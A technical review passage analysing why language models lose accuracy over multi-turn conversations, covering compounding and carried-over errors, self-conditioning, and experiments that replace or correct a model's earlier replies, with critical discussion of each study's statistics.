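Peng and colleagues examined 110 cases in which a passing turn was followed by a failing one. In 58 of them, the failure was a regression, meaning the model broke a feature that had worked before. In the other 52, the old features still worked and only the new request failed.

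*CodeFlowBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits a programming problem into functions and asks for one per turn. Later turns are clearly harder. The first functions are simple helpers, and the last one usually has to combine them. GPT-5 solved 26.5% of competition problems this way and 37.6% when it wrote all the functions in one reply. Even the best models failed on problems with more than six turns, but those problems also had much higher official difficulty ratings. In a sample of Gemini 3 Flash's errors, 52.3% came from incomplete reasoning, such as a missed special case or an algorithm that was too slow.

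Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, built the security benchmark MT-Sec by turning each of 792 single prompts into three conversations of three turns each, keeping the final task the same. They ran the original tests on the final program. The table shows the percentage of programs that were both correct and secure.

| Model | One prompt | Features added | Request changed | Code reorganized |
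|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| o4-mini | 49.4 | 30.8 | 41.6 | 42.5 |

Longer input can't explain most of the loss. On part of the benchmark, o4-mini scored 56.8% with a single prompt and 58% when two unrelated tasks came first, but only 38.7% when the user added features over three turns. Related earlier turns lower the score, possibly because the model's earlier code contains mistakes or because the request is hard to piece together from several messages. Rawal and colleagues didn't test the code from the first two turns, so they couldn't separate the two causes.

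The large drop when the user adds features may also be partly due to the scoring. For these conversations only, the researchers joined the code from all three replies before testing it, so a fault in an early reply could make the test fail even if the final reply was correct.

Security reminders had mixed effects in these conversations. o3's score rose from 31.0% to 34.8% when the last message included security advice, but only to 33.1% when every message did. Rawal and colleagues found that some models wrote secure code early on, then introduced new errors when they saw the advice again and reworked the code.

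### The missing control

None of the main experiments in these six studies compares a model's work on its own earlier code with its work on a correct version of that code. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to substitute correct code because doing so would stop early design choices from causing trouble later. That is a good reason to keep the agent's own code in the main run, but a second run with correct code would show how much harm those choices do. Across the agents they tested, the core solve rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Since the core tests cover only the current requirements, the fall could come from harder requirements, worse code to build on, or both.

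Two of the studies come close to isolating the effect of a model working from its own earlier code. Ma and colleagues' gate returns the model to its last passing version, but only after a failure, and it also gives the model the number of failed tests. Wu and colleagues rewrote 21 of their website tasks so that the model had to build the same final site from nothing. Models scored 11.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than when they started from the existing site, but they also had more to write, so the drop can't be attributed only to working from their own code.

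CodeFlowBench would make the control easy, because it already has verified code for every function. An evaluator could run each turn three times on the same problems:

1. With the functions the model wrote earlier, whatever their faults.
2. With earlier functions by the same model that passed all their tests, taken from repeated attempts if necessary.
3. With the verified functions.

If accuracy falls from turn to turn even with the verified functions, the later requests are themselves harder. The difference between the first two runs would show how much the model's earlier errors lower its accuracy. A gap between the last two would suggest that the way the model writes its code also has an effect, including through design problems that the tests don't catch.

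## How early mistakes lower later scores

A model's score can fall over a conversation even if the model is as good at the tenth turn as at the first. If it answers each turn correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing ten turns without a mistake is $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$. At 99% per turn, the chance is about 90%.

Two other processes can lower later scores. Suppose the user gives the numbers 5, 7 and −4 one at a time and asks for the running total after each. The correct totals are 5, 12 and 8. A model that writes 5, 13 and 9 added the last number correctly, but to a wrong total, so the 9 is a carried-over error. A model that writes 5, 13 and 10 made a new mistake at the third turn. If the wrong total in its history made the new mistake more likely, the effect is called self-conditioning.

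### How far independent mistakes go

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to estimate how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing $H$ steps without a mistake is $p^H$. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 95% accuracy per step can complete tasks of about 14 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99% accuracy it can manage 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a benchmark of single questions can therefore make the longest feasible task ten times longer. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects itself.

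Real results can be far from what we would predict by assuming that failures are independent. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on sequences of requests to outside software, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. Under that assumption, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains ($0.949^{20}$), but it passed 72.7%. The 90% interval is wide (45.5% to 90.9%) because the chains come from at most 13 simulated settings. Whole chains may also be graded more leniently than single subtasks.

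Uneven difficulty could also explain part of the gap. Suppose a model gets 98% of turns right in easy conversations and 60% in hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average accuracy is 79%, which would give a 9% chance of ten correct turns in a row if it applied to every conversation. But the model completes 82% of the easy ten-turn conversations without a mistake and almost none of the hard ones, so the overall rate is 41%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, accordingly treats the assumption that mistakes are independent as a useful baseline rather than an established law.

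### What happens after a mistake

A slightly richer model allows accuracy to depend on the previous turn. Let $a$ be the chance of a correct turn after a correct one, and $b$ the chance of a correct turn after a wrong one. If $x_t$ is the share of conversations that are correct at turn $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,(1 - x_t).$$

In the long run the share stops changing. Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t = x$ and solving gives

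$$x = \frac{b}{1 - a + b}.$$

Two hypothetical models both get 95% of first turns right, and both have a 95% chance of getting a turn right after a correct one ($a = 0.95$). They differ in $b$, the chance of getting a turn right after a mistake. If the first has $b = 0.30$, its share of correct turns drops to 87% by turn 5 and settles at 86%. If the second has $b = 0.60$, its share settles at 92%. A run of mistakes lasts an average of 3.3 turns ($1/b$) for the first model and 1.7 for the second.

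With a reference history that is always correct, both models would score 95%, so such a test can estimate $a$ but not $b$. Both models also complete 60% of ten-turn conversations without a mistake, so that rate doesn't distinguish them either.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Only the previous turn matters, so three mistakes in a row have the same effect as one.
- $a$ and $b$ don't change as the conversation gets longer.
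- All turns and conversations are equally hard.
- Correct reference replies affect the model as its own correct replies would.

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) fitted this two-state model to conversations in which the user kept challenging an answer without adding any information. When the challenge was "Think again", the fitted model predicted accuracy on math questions at turn 10 to within 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The long-run predictions are less reliable. When the user kept asking "Are you sure?", the formula gave Gemini a long-run accuracy of 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy measured in ten turns was 36.4%.

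*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of $a$ and $b$ in realistic work. They are based on labels that mark each step of an agent's run as correct or incorrect. A step is incorrect if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.

| Work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step | Long-run share correct, by the formula |
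|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 95% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 89% |

A large difference between $a$ and $b$ doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. In the example with easy and hard conversations, mistakes within each conversation are independent. But a wrong turn is more likely to come from a hard conversation, so pooling the conversations gives $a = 84\%$ and $b = 62\%$.

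The same problem affects *TurnBench-MS* (2025), a test of reasoning over several rounds. After a wrong conclusion, models had a 65% to 70% chance of being wrong in the next round, which rose to nearly 100% by the fifth. *TurnBench-MS* concludes that models almost completely lose the ability to recover from a run of errors. However, the games in which a model is still wrong after several rounds are probably the hardest, so the error rate would rise even if earlier errors had no effect.

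### Carried-over errors without new mistakes

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows a carried-over error almost in isolation. Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed a list of records with thinking turned off and wrote a running count with each answer. Its own answers stayed in the history. In 20 ordinary runs of 400 steps, it never miscounted.

At about step 100, Serval then changed the count in one of the model's own answers to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model added one correctly each time, but it was adding to a wrong count, so every later count was wrong too. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

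Errors also persist for long stretches of agent runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error arose 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of these no agent acted on it.

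Rahman and colleagues used judge models to separate fresh mistakes from consequences of earlier ones. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run but 39% in the last third. The two judges agreed only moderately (Cohen's κ of 0.64), so the exact shares are uncertain.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes most other reasons for failure, because the model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to plan. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. For example, if the user first names "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57.

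The researchers tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With thinking turned off and one word per turn, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers were easy on their own. Accuracy fell slowly when models only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

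The accuracy of individual turns fell too. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Carried-over errors therefore can't explain the fall, but a longer history or self-conditioning could.

To separate these causes, they gave the models reference histories in the same format, varied the share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

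- With no mistakes in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1 for the smaller models. This part of the fall comes from the length of the conversation. Larger models had less of it, and the largest (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect.
- With more mistakes in a history of the same length, accuracy fell further. This is the evidence for self-conditioning, and it appeared in the largest non-thinking models as well.

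In-context learning may explain why scale doesn't help, since larger models are better at continuing patterns, including patterns of mistakes.

With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train models to get the task right rather than to continue the text, and the software removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

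That strategy works because the user's messages contain every word named so far, so a model can ignore its old totals and compute the new one from the beginning. It couldn't do this if the user asked it to shorten the second paragraph of its own email, so the result may not apply to tasks that depend on the model's drafts.

Other remedies worked less well. Step-by-step reasoning in the visible answer didn't remove the effect in the Gemma3 models, and asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results. Keeping only the last few turns in the history helped considerably, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

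Sinha and colleagues also counted how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Serval's later study tests errors in the history and doesn't repeat the count. Because the model writes only one reply, the count doesn't measure self-conditioning across turns.

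The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated agent failures and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, but many of those repetitions could be carried-over errors rather than self-conditioning.

Removing a mistake from the history can also lower later scores if its effects remain elsewhere. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a plan, then had another model continue. The model got 66% of the next few entries right after a note that described the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% after a neutral note. But when the researchers edited the history to look as if the agent had entered the right value,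 and left the wrong value in the plan, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

### Wrong attempts at the same problem

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related effect in reasoning models. It compares a model's accuracy on a problem with its accuracy after it has read one or two wrong solutions to the same problem. The prompt told the model to check each solution before writing its own. The study covers 11 models and eight tasks in math, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles.

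For each task, the wrong solutions came from the three open models with the best results, so a model was often given another model's work. The researchers kept only problems that these three had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table shows accuracy in percent on 13 competition math problems from AIME 2025 and 132 science questions from GPQA. Because of the cost, the researchers tested the proprietary models only on math.

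| Model | AIME, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | GPQA, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 57.6 | 34.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 47.0 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
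| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 47.8 | 27.1 | 20.5 |

Cheng and colleagues summarize the drops in score as 10% to 20%, but many of the open models lost more than 20 points. With one wrong draft, no proprietary model lost more than about six points on any of the four math sets, and some lost nothing. GPT-5's drop on AIME is 12 of 208 answers, which could come from one or two problems.

The researchers used the Game of 24 to test whether the new errors resembled the old ones. The player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. A program can turn any attempt into a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where they join. The tree edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another.

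For example, suppose the numbers are 1, 3, 4 and 5 and the wrong draft is $(5+3)\times(4+1) = 40$. The correct answer $(5+3)\times(4-1)$ is close to the draft because only one operation differs. Another correct answer, $3\times(4+5-1)$, has a different structure. Cheng and colleagues compared each draft with answers the model wrote before and after reading it, and the later answers were clearly closer. A close answer can still be right, like the first one here, so the distance measures imitation rather than accuracy.

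Even when told that the draft was wrong, most models still did much worse than with no draft, except on the general-knowledge questions. GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate even when it identified the draft as wrong on its own, while the Nemotron models partly or fully recovered. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error raised its AIME 2024 accuracy with one wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored with no draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

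One experiment comes close to a rolled-forward evaluation. GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, received its own answer as a draft, and repeated this several times. Its accuracy gradually fell, but taking the majority answer from independent attempts improved accuracy. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of the wrong answers that seven open models gave on GPQA repeated a mistake already in the conversation. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because each question has only three wrong options.

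### Why the two studies disagree about reasoning models

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on. Planted mistakes had no visible effect on these models in the running-sum task, but wrong drafts lowered their accuracy on GPQA by more than 20 points. But both studies found that asking a model to check earlier work isn't a reliable fix, and that removing wrong text from the history usually helps.

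The running-sum task differs from Cheng and colleagues' task in at least three ways. Its mistakes are bare numbers from earlier turns, while a wrong draft is a full argument about the question the model has to answer. The model can ignore its old totals, but Cheng and colleagues' prompt requires it to read the draft. Adding numbers is also easy for a thinking model, whereas they chose problems that strong models sometimes fail.

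Thinking may therefore protect a model from old mistakes that it has no reason to consult, but not from a plausible wrong argument about the problem it is currently solving. To test this, an evaluator could show the model its wrong solutions to other problems, then give it a new problem of the same kind. If accuracy stays high, a mistake probably misleads the model because it concerns the same problem. Until someone runs such a test, it is unsafe to assume that reasoning models are immune to self-conditioning when they revise their own essays or programs.

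### Telling the causes apart in recorded conversations

An evaluator can often separate carried-over errors from new mistakes without running the model again. In the menu script, a total that correctly adds up the wrong prices from the previous reply is a carried-over error. The evaluator should give each turn two scores, one against the true current state and one against the model's own previous reply. A reply that returns to the true state after a mistake counts as a recovery, even though it doesn't follow from the previous reply.

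The next step is to plot the rate of new mistakes at each turn. As Serval points out, the share of conversations with no mistake so far falls even when the error rate is constant, so plotting that share can't show whether a model is getting worse. The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause. Every row except the first assumes that each turn builds on the one before.

| Cause | Score against the true state | Score against the model's previous reply | New mistakes after an earlier mistake |
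|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, separate turns | Level | Not needed | As common as after correct turns |
| Carried-over errors | Falls | Level | As common as after correct turns |
| Self-conditioning | Falls | Falls, then may level off | More common |
| Longer history or harder turns | Falls | Falls | As common at the same turn |

The comparison in the last column must hold difficulty constant, which the evaluator can do by running each script many times and comparing runs of the same script at the same turn. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain a mistake at turn 3. If the model makes a new mistake at turn 4 in 6 of those 20 runs (30%) and in 4 of the other 80 (5%), the difference is 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 4 to 46 points, so the evaluator should combine the differences from many scripts before drawing a conclusion.

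This comparison still can't prove self-conditioning. If the model chose awkward prices at turn 1, the arithmetic may be harder at both later turns, so one mistake would predict the next without causing it. To rule this out, the evaluator has to replay the same conversation with the mistaken reply corrected or replaced by neutral text.

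## Finding out whether the model's own replies caused a failure

When a model fails at turn five, its own reply at turn two may have caused the failure. The model may also have failed to combine five short messages, or failed by chance on a turn it usually gets right. To find out which, an evaluator has to change one part of the conversation at a time and run it again.

### One instruction in several pieces

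Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which won an award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) mention concerns that the paper's models are dated but consider its method and conclusions still relevant.

The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing single-prompt benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his speed, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. The other tasks involve Python functions, database queries,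 commands to outside software, table captions and summaries of documents. In four of the six tasks, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and picks the shard that best fits the model's last reply.

| Condition | What the model receives | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | The task is too hard for the model |
| CONCAT | All the pieces in one message, as a list | The splitting lost information or made the wording confusing |
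| SHARDED | At most one new piece per message, with the model's replies in between | – |
| RECAP | The SHARDED conversation, then a last message that repeats every piece | The model lost track of the earlier pieces |
| SNOWBALL | Each message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds one | The same, but with a reminder at every turn |

The researchers ran FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED ten times per instruction on 15 models from 2024 and 2025, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did worse on every task in SHARDED than in FULL. The paper reports this as both a fall from 90% to 65% and an average drop of 39%. These figures don't match, since 65 is only 28% below 90.

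The detailed results in a longer, earlier version of the paper, Laban and Hayashi (2025), show that the 39% is an average of relative drops across models and tasks. On the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, the 15 models averaged 84% in FULL, 81% in CONCAT and 49% in SHARDED.

The small difference between FULL and CONCAT suggests that splitting the instructions did little harm by itself. The researchers partly ensured this by discarding any instruction on which CONCAT scored less than 80% of FULL in trial runs. The SHARDED scores are, if anything, too high, because the model may attempt an answer at every turn, its best attempt counts, and the conversation ends as soon as an answer is right.

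Mistakes by the simulated user can't explain the drop either. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found errors by the simulator or the other automated parts in fewer than 5% of them, and errors that put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

The drop did depend on the task. When Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. A model can translate each pair of sentences almost separately, so it hardly needs to combine information from different turns.

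### Aptitude and unreliability

Because each instruction has ten runs, the researchers could also measure how much the results vary. With scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ from 0 to 100 for one instruction, they define the average performance $\bar{P}$, the aptitude $A$ and the unreliability $U$ as

$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

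So aptitude is roughly the score in a good run, and unreliability is the difference in score between a good run and a bad one. The researchers then average both over all instructions.

Suppose a model's average score on ten instructions drops from 90 to 60. If it now solves six of the instructions in every run and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last one, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

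Aptitude fell by an average of 15% and unreliability rose by 112% from FULL to SHARDED. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models could still do most of the tasks but had become much less dependable.

These measures are coarse when every answer is either right or wrong. An instruction that the model solves in five of ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, as does one it solves in eight. A model that drops from ten successes to five therefore shows no loss of aptitude. Average scores are easier to interpret. Neither aptitude nor unreliability identifies the cause of the variation.

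### Why this doesn't yet implicate the model's replies

Unlike CONCAT, SHARDED delivers the information in pieces, with the model's own replies between them. None of the five conditions keeps the pieces separate but removes the replies.

RECAP comes closest. The researchers tried it and SNOWBALL on two models, with these average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | RECAP | SNOWBALL |
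|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The last message in RECAP contains the same information as the single message in CONCAT, yet RECAP scores are 14 to 18 points lower. Something earlier in the conversation must be lowering the scores. It could be the model's own replies, the scattered user messages, or the extra length.

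Laban and Hayashi also used the transcripts to compare scores by when the model first attempted an answer. In the code and math tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Laban and Hayashi suggest that an early attempt rests on guesses, which the model later fails to drop. But this comparison mixes different problems, and a model may answer too early mainly on the harder ones.

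To control for difficulty, they compared the length of replies across ten runs of the same model on the same instruction. The two runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the two with the longest scored 35.6. This is still weak evidence that long replies do harm. Attempts tend to get longer as a conversation goes on, and the conversation stops at the first right answer, so an early success also keeps the average length down.

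*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) explains the drop differently, attributing it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* found a similar drop in question answering, whether or not the model could consult retrieved documents. In that study, Llama-3.3-70B scored 5.1 points higher than a Gemma model when both received the full question, but about the same when the question came in pieces. Neither paper shows how much the model's own replies contribute to the drop.

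### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* adds the missing condition. The researchers first ran the same split instructions on GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Unlike Laban and colleagues, they scored only the last reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score fell by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen) from FULL to SHARDED. Newer models therefore also lose accuracy when an instruction arrives in pieces.

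They then replayed the finished conversations. They kept the recorded user messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. A higher score after the replacement means that the earlier replies had done more harm than good.

| Conversations | Average change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,973 | +0.027 | +0.013 to +0.041 |
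| Actions (commands to outside software) | +0.223 | +0.181 to +0.265 |
| Database | +0.036 | −0.007 to +0.080 |
| Code | −0.133 | −0.180 to −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 | −0.186 to −0.111 |

The models' own replies did a lot of harm in the Actions task but helped in the Code task, a difference that the average doesn't show. They may have helped in Code because an earlier draft of a program is useful even when incomplete.

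The average gap between FULL and SHARDED was about 0.186, so replacing the replies closed only a seventh of it. Replacing them removes their useful content along with their mistakes, and the +0.027 is the net result of these two effects, which partly cancel out. The mistakes could therefore cause more than a seventh of the gap.

The replacement also makes the history much shorter, which could itself raise the score. To test this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the score rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so a shorter history probably doesn't explain the gain in this group. But the interval for the difference, −0.039 to +0.035, is too wide to rule out an effect of length as large as the overall average of +0.027. The same word repeated hundreds of times may also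 be easier to ignore than ordinary text.

### How many of the rescues were luck

On the four right-or-wrong tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). The first figure alone is not enough to conclude that the models' own replies caused half of the failures.

But some failures would also have become successes if the researchers had run the same conversation again. The paper compares each replay with the original run and reports no replay with the history unchanged, so we don't know how often this would have happened.

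The successes that turned into failures give a rough idea of how many rescues were luck. If "Acknowledged" had no effect, the replay would be a second attempt at the same last reply, and failures should turn into successes about as often as successes turn into failures. Up to about 195 of the 303 rescues could therefore be luck. The other 108 are too many to explain by chance. They are 5.6% of the 1,924 conversations, a much smaller effect than one might infer from the 50.9% figure.

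This estimate is cautious, because removing the model's earlier replies probably did cause some of the 195 new failures. In the Code task especially, the model may have needed the drafts that the researchers removed.

### Changing one reply at a time

To find out which replies mattered, the researchers selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when given the full instruction. They replaced one assistant reply with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and had the model write new versions of all its later replies to the recorded user messages. Repeating this for every reply except the last gave 1,440 usable replays, about six per conversation.

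At least one replacement raised the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). On tasks scored as right or wrong, at least one replacement turned the failure into a success in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%). Replies near the end mattered about as much as earlier ones.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If an unchanged replay of a failed conversation succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

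$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

| Chance of a lucky success per attempt | At least one success in six attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 47% |

A 10% chance of succeeding by luck would therefore produce almost all of the 48.4%, even if no single reply had any influence.

The other 80 conversations came from the caption and summary tasks, which are scored on a continuous scale. In 75 of them, at least one replacement raised the score. We would expect close to that many by chance alone, since a new caption or summary will rarely get the same score as the old one, and six attempts will usually include a better one. The researchers had also picked conversations with low scores, which tend to rise on a second try.

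Results varied even though the researchers always used the model's most likely next word (a temperature of 0). They repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice each, and only 43 gave the same result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. Laban and Hayashi saw something similar in a smaller experiment. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 with the full instruction but about 30 when the instruction came in pieces, even with the simulated user also at 0.

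Small differences build up over the turns, so chance affects the outcome more when the model rewrites several replies than when it rewrites only the last. The model therefore has to rewrite the same number of replies in an unchanged replay as in the replay it is compared with.

Replays of this kind also leave out the user's reaction. Someone who asks for a function and gets the reply "Acknowledged" would ask where the function is instead of adding the next requirement. The researchers say their results hold only for the recorded user messages. Some of those messages may not fit the changed history, for example when the user answers a question that is no longer in it.

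The method suits split instructions, but not a request to revise the model's own draft, which the replacement would delete.

### Removing replies from real conversations

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang and colleagues asked whether models need their earlier replies in real chats. They took 350 conversations from two public collections and had four models answer each user message after the first, using different versions of the conversation history.

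| Version | Earlier user messages | Earlier assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | All | All |
| Summarized | All | A one-sentence summary of each |
| Assistant omitted | All | A placeholder that says a response was provided |
| Last turn only | Only the latest | Only the latest |
| Delete everything | None | None |

GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one written after the full history. By the researchers' criterion, summaries led to answers of comparable quality for three of the four models, and so did the last exchange alone. The placeholder did so for only one model. The criterion is lenient, since a version could win up to about ten percentage points less often than the full history and still count as comparable.

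Despite the paper's title, this main test used reference histories. The assistant replies came from the recorded chats, so models other than the ones being tested had written them.

A second test in the appendix fed each model its own replies. GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model did better with the placeholders, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 (the strongest of the four) did better when they could see their own replies.

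How much the replies matter also depends on the kind of message. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of later messages as self-contained, 30.5% as follow-ups with concrete feedback and 33.1% as follow-ups without it. For the self-contained requests, answers were similar in quality with the full history and with the placeholders, so an average over all messages understates how much the replies matter when the user refers to them. These percentages come from English conversations of five to ten rounds that the researchers selected by keyword, so they may not hold for other chats.

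The placeholder version also included an instruction in the system prompt to focus only on the user's latest message, which could change the answers even if the model's earlier replies had no effect.

Huang and colleagues also tested three small open models on the 103 split math problems from Laban and colleagues' experiment, this time with the models' own replies in the history. Accuracy partly recovered when placeholders replaced those replies. In some cases, the model made up a missing detail early on and kept using it after the user gave the real one.

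### Context pollution

The researchers call this context pollution, meaning that something in an earlier reply wrongly shapes a later one. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for it in 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found it in 104 (14.3%). These came from 59 of 150 conversations. The three most common kinds were:

- Intent override (39 cases): the model follows the content or style of an earlier reply instead of the user's new request.
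- Code carryover (30 cases): the model reuses code that no longer fits.
- Factual carryover (27 cases): the model repeats a false claim from an earlier reply.

A control experiment tested whether a long history alone could cause these problems. It replaced the assistant's replies in all 96 cases with text of the same length from Wikipedia articles or unrelated code. When GPT-5.2 answered again, the judge found no pollution in any of the cases.

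This result is less impressive than it sounds. The judge was looking for material carried over from earlier replies, but filler had replaced those replies. There was also no rerun with the original replies, so some of the 96 problems might not have recurred even with those replies in place. The filler itself could also affect the model's response. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized because its earlier replies appeared to be garbage.

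A better test would change only the part of each reply that seems to have carried over. In the case where a setting from old UMAP code ended up in new t-SNE code, the evaluator could delete that setting from the old code and see whether the model still adds it to the new code.

### Correcting the reply instead of removing it

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a practical version of this in *In-Place Feedback*. Normally, a user who spots a mistake points it out in a new message, and the wrong reply stays in the history. With in-place feedback, the user corrects the mistake inside the model's reply and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues from there.

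A language model with access to the right answer played the user, and a second model made the edits. As a control, which they call localized feedback, the researchers sent the same edited reply as a new message but left the old conversation in place. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after nine rounds of feedback.

| Problems and model | Ordinary feedback | Localized feedback | In-place feedback |
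|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science), Gemma-3-4B | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma-3-4B | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |

For Gemma on GPQA, almost all of the gain came from receiving the edited text, and removing the faulty history added only 1.6 points. For Qwen on MATH-hard, the edited text helped only when the model continued directly from it without the old conversation. Someone comparing only ordinary and in-place feedback would have attributed both gains to the clean history.

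The last step still changes two things at once, because the model continues an unfinished reply instead of answering a message. Also, only 40.6% of the editor's edits were appropriate with Gemma on MATH-hard, so a careful person might get better results.

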